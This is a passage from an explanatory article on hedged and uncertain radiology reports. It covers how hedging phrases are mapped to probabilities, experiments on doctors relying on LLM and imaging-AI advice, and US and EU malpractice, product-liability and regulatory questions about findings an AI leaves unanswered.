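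Standard scales are meant to solve this by tying a short list of terms to probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues proposed five terms covering the range from under 10% to over 90%. In their survey, 86% of referring doctors welcomed the idea, compared with 68% of radiologists. The Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York introduced such a list over five years and reports that it eventually won broad support. When use is voluntary, uptake rises only modestly to moderately, according to *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*. The same paper describes research on appendicitis and prostate cancer in which radiologists' certainty scores closely tracked what pathologists later found.

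Even when a standard scale defines terms like "likely", radiologists may still be poorly calibrated in how they use them. MIT News describes research on measuring and correcting this calibration.

### How Lunguage++ turns phrases into probabilities

Developers who train AI on old reports cannot ask each radiologist what they meant by "may represent". Rabaey and colleagues estimated how much certainty the wording expressed for each of the 2,066 tentative findings in their collection, and released the result in 2025 as a dataset called Lunguage++. Earlier researchers had asked experts to rate phrases directly, but the ratings were inconsistent. Rabaey's team instead asked the simpler question of which of two sentences expressed more certainty.

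The team first used a language model to extract the hedging phrases and kept the 42 that occurred at least ten times. The most common was "or", as in "collapse or pneumonia", with 373 uses, followed by "likely" with 239. Four language models then each compared every pair of phrases ten times in real sentences from reports, which gave 34,440 comparisons. The researchers masked the name of the finding so that the models would judge only the wording.

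TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of competitive games, converted these results into a score for each phrase. A phrase gains points when a model rates it as more certain than the phrase it is compared with. "Less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07, and "most likely" scored highest, at 43.44.

Every tentative sentence in the collection then "played" against phrases with similar scores until its own rank settled. This step takes context into account, because "probably pneumonia given patient history" can convey a different certainty from "probably pneumonia". Finally, an S-shaped curve turns the score *μ* into a probability:

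*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*μ* − *μ*₀)))

Here *μ*₀ is the score that corresponds to 50%, and *α* controls how steeply the curve rises. The researchers set both by choosing probabilities for the lowest and highest phrases, with the help of two radiologists.

The comparisons determine the order of the phrases, but the percentages depend heavily on the probabilities assigned to the two end phrases. If "less likely" stands for 10% and "most likely" for 90%, then *α* is 0.121, *μ*₀ is 25.3, and a sentence with a score of 30 has a probability of 64%. If the two phrases stand for 20% and 95%, the same sentence has a probability of 79%.

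To check the ranking, six doctors compared 50 pairs of phrases. They agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of pairs, averaging 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The doctors also agreed substantially with each other, with a kappa of 0.72. Doctors may agree fairly well on which of two phrases is stronger even if they disagree on what each means on its own, though some of the pairs were probably easy.

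The probabilities in Lunguage++ describe what a sentence conveys, not how often the finding was present.

### Do hedged reports lead to more tests?

Radiologists often warn that hedging leads to unnecessary scans. In a typical account from MIT News, "possible" pneumonia may prompt a follow-up scan, while "likely" pneumonia can lead to immediate treatment. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* also links the lack of standard wording to higher costs and low-value care. These accounts are plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because patients with hedged reports tend to be harder to diagnose and would probably have more tests however their reports were worded.

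Doctors sometimes respond to an uncertain imaging report by treating the patient without further tests. Westafer, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism*, interviewed 25 emergency doctors and 17 hospital doctors in the United States. They asked about CT reports that leave it unclear whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Many of the doctors saw starting blood thinners as "erring on the side of caution" and left further tests to whoever treated the patient next. Time pressure and local custom discouraged them from repeating the scan.

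Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so an unnecessary prescription may do more harm than an unnecessary scan. The interviews record what doctors say they do and cannot show how often they do it, but they are a reason to count treatments as well as scans when measuring the harm caused by a hedge.

Most of the doctors Westafer's team interviewed also resisted putting numbers on the uncertainty, and many worried that a number would leave them without a clear course of action. An AI system that reports "pulmonary embolism, 35%" could similarly leave a ward doctor unsure whether to repeat the scan, order a different test or start treatment.

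### Confident models and expert readers

In an experiment that Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published in August 2026, ten readers used advice from language models on 100 chest cases. The cases included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. The results come from AuntMinnie's report on the study, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

The researchers deliberately used one accurate source of advice and one poor one. GPT-5, given clinical details and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, got 76% of the diagnoses right. GPT-4o, given the clinical details and the images themselves, got 27% right. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the descriptions, but the models also differed, so the experiment cannot show how much the descriptions contributed.

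Song and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio shows how those odds change with some factor. The last column of this table applies each ratio to a 50% chance as an example.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Successful use of the advice | 3.82 | 79% |
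| Greater reader expertise | Successful use of the advice | 2.06 | 67% |
| Better explanation | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Better explanation | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

The ratios do not show that the model's confidence matters more than the reader's expertise, because each refers to one step on a scale and AuntMinnie does not give the size of the steps. The researchers also did not assign confidence at random. A model tends to be right more often when it is confident, so readers who accept its confident suggestions will do well even if they ignore the confidence. The association was somewhat weaker among experts, perhaps because they needed the model less.

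More worryingly, well-argued explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, as well as less likely to reject right ones. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall, and the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura.

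Expertise offered some protection against such errors, but a ward doctor reading a partial report at night may have much less expertise than the radiologist who would normally interpret the image.

### A single answer, a list or an explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared ways of presenting advice. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, including any mistakes it made. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 cases, which each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

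| GPT-4's output | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to +11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% in first place, 80% anywhere in the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to +9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points (+5.3 to +19.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Only the step-by-step explanation clearly beat working alone. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, because the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189.

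The list of five diagnoses is a form of hedge, since it favours one without ruling out the others. The list and the step-by-step output each included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, but the list barely helped radiologists. They may already be good at thinking of possible diagnoses and need more help choosing between them.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors. The overall accuracy figures can't establish that, because the step-by-step advice was also correct in 16 cases, compared with 15 for the plain answer. That one extra case could account for as much as five points of the 7.2-point difference in accuracy between the two groups.

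The ranking of the formats is also less certain than the benefit over working without AI. After the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar factors, the step-by-step group still did much better than the radiologists without AI, but its advantage over each of the other two AI groups was no longer statistically significant.

The Seoul results suggest that explanations are likely to backfire when most of the AI's advice is wrong. If most of the advice is right, readers gain more from accepting good suggestions than they lose by accepting bad ones. But GPT-4o was right on only 27% of the Seoul cases, so a persuasive explanation would usually have supported a wrong diagnosis. In a partial report, a fluent explanation of why the model's answer is probably right is therefore riskiest for the findings where the model is least reliable.

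### Trust and correct reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Correct reliance means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A doctor who accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time relies on it incorrectly in 20% of cases, regardless of how much the doctor reports trusting it.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, measured physicians' trust but not whether they relied on the software correctly. The software outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine and can add a coloured map showing where the outline is uncertain. Nine physicians each judged 15 cases with the map and 15 without it.

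| Average result | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

These changes could be good or bad. The map may have helped the physicians check the outlines faster by directing them to the doubtful areas, or it may have reassured them so that they checked less. The researchers chose ten of the 30 cases for their poor outlines, and a useful map should have lowered trust in those cases. The published averages combine good and poor outlines, so they don't show whether it did. Nobody measured whether the physicians corrected the errors or planned better operations.

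The map correctly highlighted the faulty areas in four of the five cases where the outline had obviously failed. In a larger test, about one in ten of the outlines that the software classed as low in uncertainty was unreliable. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians, by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 among the most senior. Duan and colleagues call this the greatest benefit, but the least experienced physicians may equally have been the easiest to reassure. With three physicians at each level, the gap may also reflect differences between individuals.

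In another experiment, trust fell while accuracy rose. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students. The participants first judged each examination without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally saw its decision with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

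| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Average trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified radiographers. This was a sensible reaction to an AI that was wrong nearly half the time, but anyone who judged the tool by trust scores would have missed the rise in participants' accuracy. No group looked at the images again without AI, so some of that rise may have come from the second look.

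People could not rely on the displayed confidence to spot the AI's errors. On one examination, the AI was 99.3% confident in a wrong verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers, though these falls may be due to chance. Every verdict came with a percentage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the verdict.

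In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Forty-one of the 57 asked people how much they trusted the system, while only six measured whether trust matched the system's performance. Of 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. At least seven studies reported both.

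### What radiologists say about doubt and visible errors

Radiologists who use AI complain that it gives an answer even when they would remain uncertain. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium, five of them radiologists. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most useful in ambiguous cases, but they also had the least confidence in its answers there.

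*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews in Thailand with 11 radiologists, who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for about four years, and 10 AI specialists. Both groups wanted the software to show confidence levels. One participant suggested hiding ambiguous results or clearly marking them as uncertain, particularly for diseases such as tuberculosis that are hard to judge without the patient's history. But the radiologists warned against cluttered screens, and one AI specialist pointed out that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place.

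Visible mistakes damage trust. The Thai radiologists described software that repeatedly mistook nipple shadows or heart monitor wires for disease, which made them doubt its other results. Strong and colleagues cite research in which trust fell sharply after people saw an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range.

People can lose trust only over errors they notice, and those may not be the most dangerous ones. If the software marks a nipple shadow, a radiologist recognises it at once and can ignore the mark. A missed cancer may go undetected for months, and nobody may ever connect it with the software. Radiologists could therefore lose trust in a tool that marks too much and keep trusting one that misses disease, even though false marks did much less harm than misses in the British mammogram experiment.

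*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. Three said they would tolerate false positives, as long as there weren't too many, if the tool caught things a person might miss. All 18 named speed as a factor in whether they would use a tool, and two said that even a very accurate one would not be worth a long delay. A tool that hedges half its findings would therefore have to let radiologists check each hedged finding very quickly.

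### Does hedging prevent errors, or do people ignore it?

There is only weak evidence that hedged AI output protects against overreliance by making people think twice about an answer. The Seoul team's result for model confidence may only mean that confident advice was more often right. Rainey's participants followed some wrong verdicts despite seeing the AI's confidence, though high scores such as 99.3% gave them no reason to hesitate. In the earlier experiment on invented breast cases, residents had little confidence in the AI's wrong risk estimates but still chose worse plans when they saw them.

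The opposing argument is that people ignore constant hedging or respond to it with needless tests. They might ignore it because it barely helps them tell which findings are likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 findings, 100 of them wrong. If it hedges 900 findings, including 92 of the wrong ones, then about 10% of the hedged findings are wrong, compared with 8% of the others. If it hedges only 150, including 60 of the wrong ones, then 40% of the hedged findings are wrong, compared with about 5% of the others, so a reader has good reason to check those 150.

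A hedge can be useful even if most of the suspicions behind it prove wrong. In *Analysing false‐positive errors when Australian radiographers use preliminary image evaluation*, radiographers gave emergency doctors a first opinion on X-rays and could mark a case "unsure". Radiologists later reported 73% of the unsure cases as negative, which leaves about 27% that were not. The paper suggests that such precautionary marks may contribute to diagnostic error. But with the penalties used earlier, where a miss is penalised 50 times as heavily as a review, a 27% chance of disease easily justifies asking a radiologist to look.

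The doctors in Westafer's interviews often treated patients instead of testing them further, so the claim about needless tests is too simple. None of these experiments varied how often hedges appeared, so they can't show whether people stop noticing hedges that appear on every report.

There is no direct evidence on diagnostic error for either argument. Spitzer's team compared a single diagnosis with a list, and Jabbour's team compared a prediction with a withheld one. Neither compared a plain statement of a wrong finding with a hedged statement of the same finding. For the breathless patient, researchers could test this by randomly assigning ward doctors to read "no pneumothorax", "pneumothorax unlikely" or "pneumothorax not answered, lung tips outside the picture". They would then count how many doctors in each group ordered another X-ray and how many pneumothoraces they missed, to see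 whether "unlikely" led to fewer misses than "no".

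## Who is legally responsible for a finding the AI left open?

In the United States, the doctor who receives a partial answer, or the hospital, probably remains responsible for most findings the AI left open. The manufacturer is harder to sue, especially if its licence gives the clinic the final decision. This is an inference from general rules, because no published juror study or court decision appears to have dealt with a case in which an AI openly declined to answer. In the closest available evidence, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality that an AI had either found or also missed. In the European Union, new rules that apply from December 2026 make software manufacturers easier to sue.

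### Malpractice and product liability

A US patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Breach depends on the standard of care. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* contrasts an older standard with a newer one. The older standard is the care that a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances, which in practice meant what most practitioners did. The newer standard, from a 2024 Restatement (a summary of the law that the American Law Institute writes for judges), is the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. The Restatement adds: "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care."

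The difference between the two standards could matter when a doctor overlooks an AI's flag. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians left more disease untreated after the AI deferred than when they worked alone. If overlooking flags became common, a doctor could argue under the older standard that colleagues do the same. That argument fails under the newer standard if the profession thinks a competent doctor would have checked. But the newer standard comes from a Restatement, which isn't binding in a state until its courts adopt it.

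Product liability concerns the product rather than the doctor's conduct. A patient can claim that the design was defective or that the manufacturer gave an inadequate warning. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined 51 court decisions on physical injuries involving software, in and outside medicine, and found that patients struggle with such claims. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. The patient has to explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it did, which is difficult with an opaque model.

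Some patients also face preemption, under which federal approval of a device blocks certain claims in state courts. The US Supreme Court applied it to devices that had gone through full premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had largely refused to apply it to a device that reached the market because it resembled an existing one. Most radiology software takes that second route, so preemption is probably less of a barrier here.

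In product law, a flag that the AI left a finding open most closely resembles a warning. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which courts developed for drugs, a manufacturer warns the doctor instead of the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) explains that an adequate warning to the doctor discharges the manufacturer's duty to the patient. The doctor must then tell the patient what they need to know. If courts extend the doctrine to image software, a manufacturer could argue that "pneumothorax not answered" was an adequate warning.

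### A heart report with only "normal" and "abnormal"

The Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) involved a reassuring report based on incomplete checks, rather than a flag. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set protocols and reported each result as "normal" or "abnormal".

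The software reported the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's left ventricle as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. A cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow said the electrocardiogram was too poor to interpret and that he would have asked for another. Other doctors, including another of the widow's experts, considered it readable and normal.

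A system with flags could have reported "measurements normal, images not interpreted". This may or may not have saved Sampson, but it would have given the clinic written notice that a step was missing.

Alabama's Supreme Court revived the negligence claim against the doctors because nobody had properly presented it to the trial court, so the decision does not establish whether they were negligent. Mello and Guha say the claim went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right conclusion themselves, which makes the ruling sound more informative than it is.

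The negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons, including its licence, according to the law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those points.

However, the court let a fraud claim against HeartWise continue because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its programme. A brochure had advertised comprehensive screening, and his mother testified that they both believed the tests would either diagnose a heart condition or rule one out. A manufacturer that advertises a complete reading and then leaves many findings open might face a similar claim, even if its licence makes the doctor responsible for every diagnosis.

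### What mock jurors think of a missed finding

Some radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment feared being sued if they ignored an AI mark, and a study in the journal *NEJM AI* suggests the fear is reasonable. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their team asked 1,334 US adults to judge invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, which differed in the information given about an AI.

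The results below are for the brain bleed and come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
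| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and its error rate | Below 72.9% |

When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, a difference that chance could explain. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern. When the AI had found the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient, more than when the AI had missed it.

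Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This fits the cases where the AI found the bleed, but it doesn't explain why learning the error rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. In that case, support for the patient fell from half to a third. Perhaps participants who learned that the AI sometimes misses bleeds concluded that some bleeds are hard to see, and so forgave the radiologist for missing this one.

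In every version, the radiologist was wrong and the patient was harmed. When a radiologist correctly overrules a false alarm, no patient is injured and no one sues. Doctors therefore risk much more by rejecting an AI's positive result than by accepting it, and the easiest way to protect themselves is to order another scan. Baird and Bernstein both warn that these scans would cost patients money and make them anxious.

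Studies of treatment advice found a related pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts largely determine whether a doctor met the standard of care. Participants rated how reasonable a chemotherapy decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings when the AI recommended the standard dose.

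| Participants | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Following the AI therefore didn't always protect doctors. It helped most when the AI's advice matched ordinary medical practice. An AI that flags a finding gives no advice to accept or reject, so ordinary practice would probably be the main test.

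These participants judged short written cases on their own, while real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which facts influence people's judgments than of how often a radiologist would lose a lawsuit.

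### One reading or two

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), later published in *Nature Health*, reports the same group's next experiment, which used the brain bleed again but changed what the radiologist did. The AI correctly reported the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI, then again with the AI's result.

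Of the 142 people told that the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 (about 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 (53%) of the 140 told that the radiologist had read it twice. That 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. Although this comparison is between two separate experiments, it suggests that reading the scan twice removed most or all of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI.

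The two versions differed in the number of readings, but also in that the radiologist who read twice had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that this first opinion might be enough by itself to produce the legal benefit. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit by having radiologists record a brief judgement before they open the AI's output, which would take much less time than two full readings. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need a third group in which both readings followed the AI's result.

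The researchers did not test two readings when the AI had missed the bleed (AJMC, 2026), or an AI that gave no answer.

### When the AI's output stays on file

An AI flag can serve as evidence only if someone saves a record of it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Mello advises hospitals to document the AI's inputs, outputs and software version, and the clinician's reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

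Saving the AI's results may also change how radiologists read images. In the chest X-ray experiment with sham AI results, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists before one session that the hospital would save the AI's results and before another that it would not. In a third session, radiologists were again told the results would be saved, and a box marked any area the AI flagged as suspicious. The table shows how often radiologists made the wrong decision about a follow-up CT scan when the AI was wrong.

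| Condition | Cancers not followed up | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Most of the harm came from the AI's wrong results. Keeping those results raised the rate of needless scans by a further 5.5 percentage points and the rate of missed cancers by a further 6.3 points, though the second increase could be due to chance. The researchers analysed only five radiologists. They excluded a sixth, who doubted the cover story and had not noticed the instructions about saving. Each radiologist saw eight false alarms and four misses from the AI, so the differences were roughly two readings out of 40 and one out of 20.

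Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists were reluctant to leave a record of disagreement because agreeing with a stored AI result looks legally safer. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital. The box seemed to reduce missed cancers, but every radiologist saw it in the last session, after already reading the same X-rays three times.

Radiologists report this pressure to varying degrees. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 21 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Radiologists in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in Britain's NHS, had similar worries at first but soon became comfortable overruling it. They pointed out that, unlike the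 software, they had access to the patient's history and earlier images.

Deleting the AI's output would be a poor solution for partial answers, though it might relieve some of the pressure. If the hospital deletes a flag, a doctor who checked the finding loses proof of responding to it, and a patient whose doctor ignored it loses proof of the warning.

### Three lawsuits over the same X-ray

Suppose the shadow behind the breathless patient's heart is pneumonia, but the radiologist reports no pneumonia. The patient gets no antibiotics and dies. Her family sues, and their case depends partly on what the AI reported.

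**If the AI reported pneumonia,** the radiologist is in the worst position because, as with the brain bleed that the AI found, the family's lawyer can point to a correct answer on the screen. The radiologist's best defences would be an independent reading made before the AI's result appeared, and evidence of how often the AI's reports of pneumonia are wrong. Without them, roughly 73% might side with the family, as in the experiment, although the radiologist could well get more sympathy for missing a faint shadow on a bedside X-ray than for missing a bleed on a CT scan.

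When the AI reported no pneumonia and the radiologist made the same mistake, about half of the mock jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third when jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. The family might also sue the manufacturer, but in most US states a miss alone would not be enough, and they would have to identify a defect and a safer design. They could also sue the hospital. In a training example about a sepsis alarm that doesn't go off, Mello asks what the hospital had told its nurses about the tool's performance and whether it should have let the tool replace their usual checks.

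**The AI flagged pneumonia as unanswered.** No juror study or court decision appears to have tested this version, so what follows is inference.

Because the flag does not contradict the radiologist, a lawyer can't tell the jury that the AI detected the pneumonia and the radiologist overruled it. This should bring the result closer to the 56% for a case without AI. But the flag also proves that the radiologist knew the question was open. A jury that might forgive a radiologist for looking carefully at a doubtful shadow and misjudging it would probably be harsher on one who saw "needs a radiologist" and did nothing.

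The outcome may therefore depend on what happened after the flag. A radiologist who looked at the area behind the heart, compared it with an old X-ray and recorded a judgement has evidence of independent work, much like the radiologist who read the brain scan twice. If nobody opened the image because the flag went to an unread inbox, the hospital may be more at fault than any doctor. Mello and Guha describe a lawsuit against a hospital that allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. The patients could sue for ordinary negligence because updating the software was an administrative task. Failing to send flags to a named person could lead to a similar claim.

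The missing lung tips are a clearer case, because any competent reader should notice that the image ends too low, with or without AI. A flag on pneumothorax therefore adds no new duty to order another X-ray, but the flag does make it harder for the doctor to claim not to have noticed. The family would still have to prove causation by showing that a second X-ray would probably have revealed the pneumothorax in time to treat it.

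Researchers could test the third version cheaply by adding groups to the brain bleed experiment. Participants would learn that the AI gave no answer on bleeding, and that the radiologist either did or did not record a separate check. The groups would have to be larger than in the *Nature Health* study. With about 140 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 17 points or more. Detecting a rise from 56% to 64% would take nearly 600 people per group.

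### Who gains from a flag?

The argument for flags is that they give the doctor notice of an open question while there is still time to act on it. A doctor has no reason to check for a finding the AI silently omits, and a wrong answer discourages checking. A flag also fits the learned intermediary doctrine better than a confident error does. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the doctrine assumes doctors can evaluate a product's risks, which fails when a language model produces fluent but invented evidence. But a doctor who reads that the lung tips are outside the picture can verify it at a glance.

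The argument against is that a manufacturer could flag too much, because other people do the work that a flag creates. Under the earlier cost rule, with penalties of 50, 5 and 1 for a miss, a false alarm and a flag, a system should flag findings with a probability between 0.02 and 0.80. Suppose the manufacturer bears the full penalty for wrong answers but only a tenth of the penalty for a flag, perhaps through annoyed customers. Its best limits are then

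0.1/50 = 0.002 and 1 − 0.1/5 = 0.98

The breathless patient's effusion, with a probability of 0.97, now falls inside the band. The system would flag this obvious finding instead of answering, because the manufacturer's expected penalty is 0.15 for answering and 0.1 for flagging.

This argument is weakest in assuming that manufacturers pay for wrong answers. In the US they often may not, because product claims are hard to win and a licence like HeartWise's can protect them well. A manufacturer that seldom pays for errors has little legal reason to flag anything, and a tool that answers everything is easier to sell. Too few flags may therefore be the more immediate problem in the US. Overflagging becomes more likely if the law makes manufacturers bear more of the cost of wrong answers but treats every flag as a complete defence.

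Courts could refuse to treat the model's deferral as a warning. A warning has to be adequate, and a doctor who receives the same one on every X-ray learns nothing from it. The display also matters. Mello and Guha describe *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. By analogy, a patient might argue that a manufacturer could foresee doctors mistaking a bare "the model defers to you" for an all-clear, since Jabbour and colleagues have already raised that possibility. Most states require the patient to identify a safer design, which could be a flag that gives the reason for the deferral.

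Hospitals can settle in the contract who pays for what without waiting for the courts, and Mello and Guha advise them to use their bargaining power as buyers to do so. For instance, the developer could pay for errors in the output and the hospital for misuse. A contract for a system that gives partial answers would also need to limit the share of findings the system may leave open. Otherwise, the developer could avoid paying for errors by making the system answer less.

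Doctors' organisations want the law to change. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets contract clauses that protect vendors from paying, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when AI products injure patients, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

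A liability shield makes sense for a doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong answer, but it would be harder to justify for one who ignored a flag, since the flag showed the product's limitation when it mattered. Shielding both would remove one of the few legal pressures on doctors to follow up findings the AI left open.

### US and EU rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-analysis software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software intended to analyse medical images. The FDA's requirements depend on the intended use, which the agency can infer from the manufacturer's labelling, advertising and other statements. Its rule for radiology triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading list, is the closest to a rule on open findings. Such software may not remove cases from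 the list, and the usual reading remains the default for every case, so a radiologist can't treat a scan as negative because the software didn't flag it.

Intended use can also determine which gaps need a flag on each report. If a manufacturer sells a tool only for effusions and pneumothoraces, its labelling should already make clear that it does not assess pneumonia. But readers can't learn from the labelling that a particular X-ray cuts off the tips of the lungs, so the report would need to flag that. FDA authorisation determines whether a company may sell the tool, but who pays for an injury is mostly a matter of state law.

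The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic image software as high-risk. This category includes AI that is a medical device requiring assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of such a device. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Flagging each open finding would be one good way to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

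Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would begin to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind a hospital that uses such a tool in December 2026.

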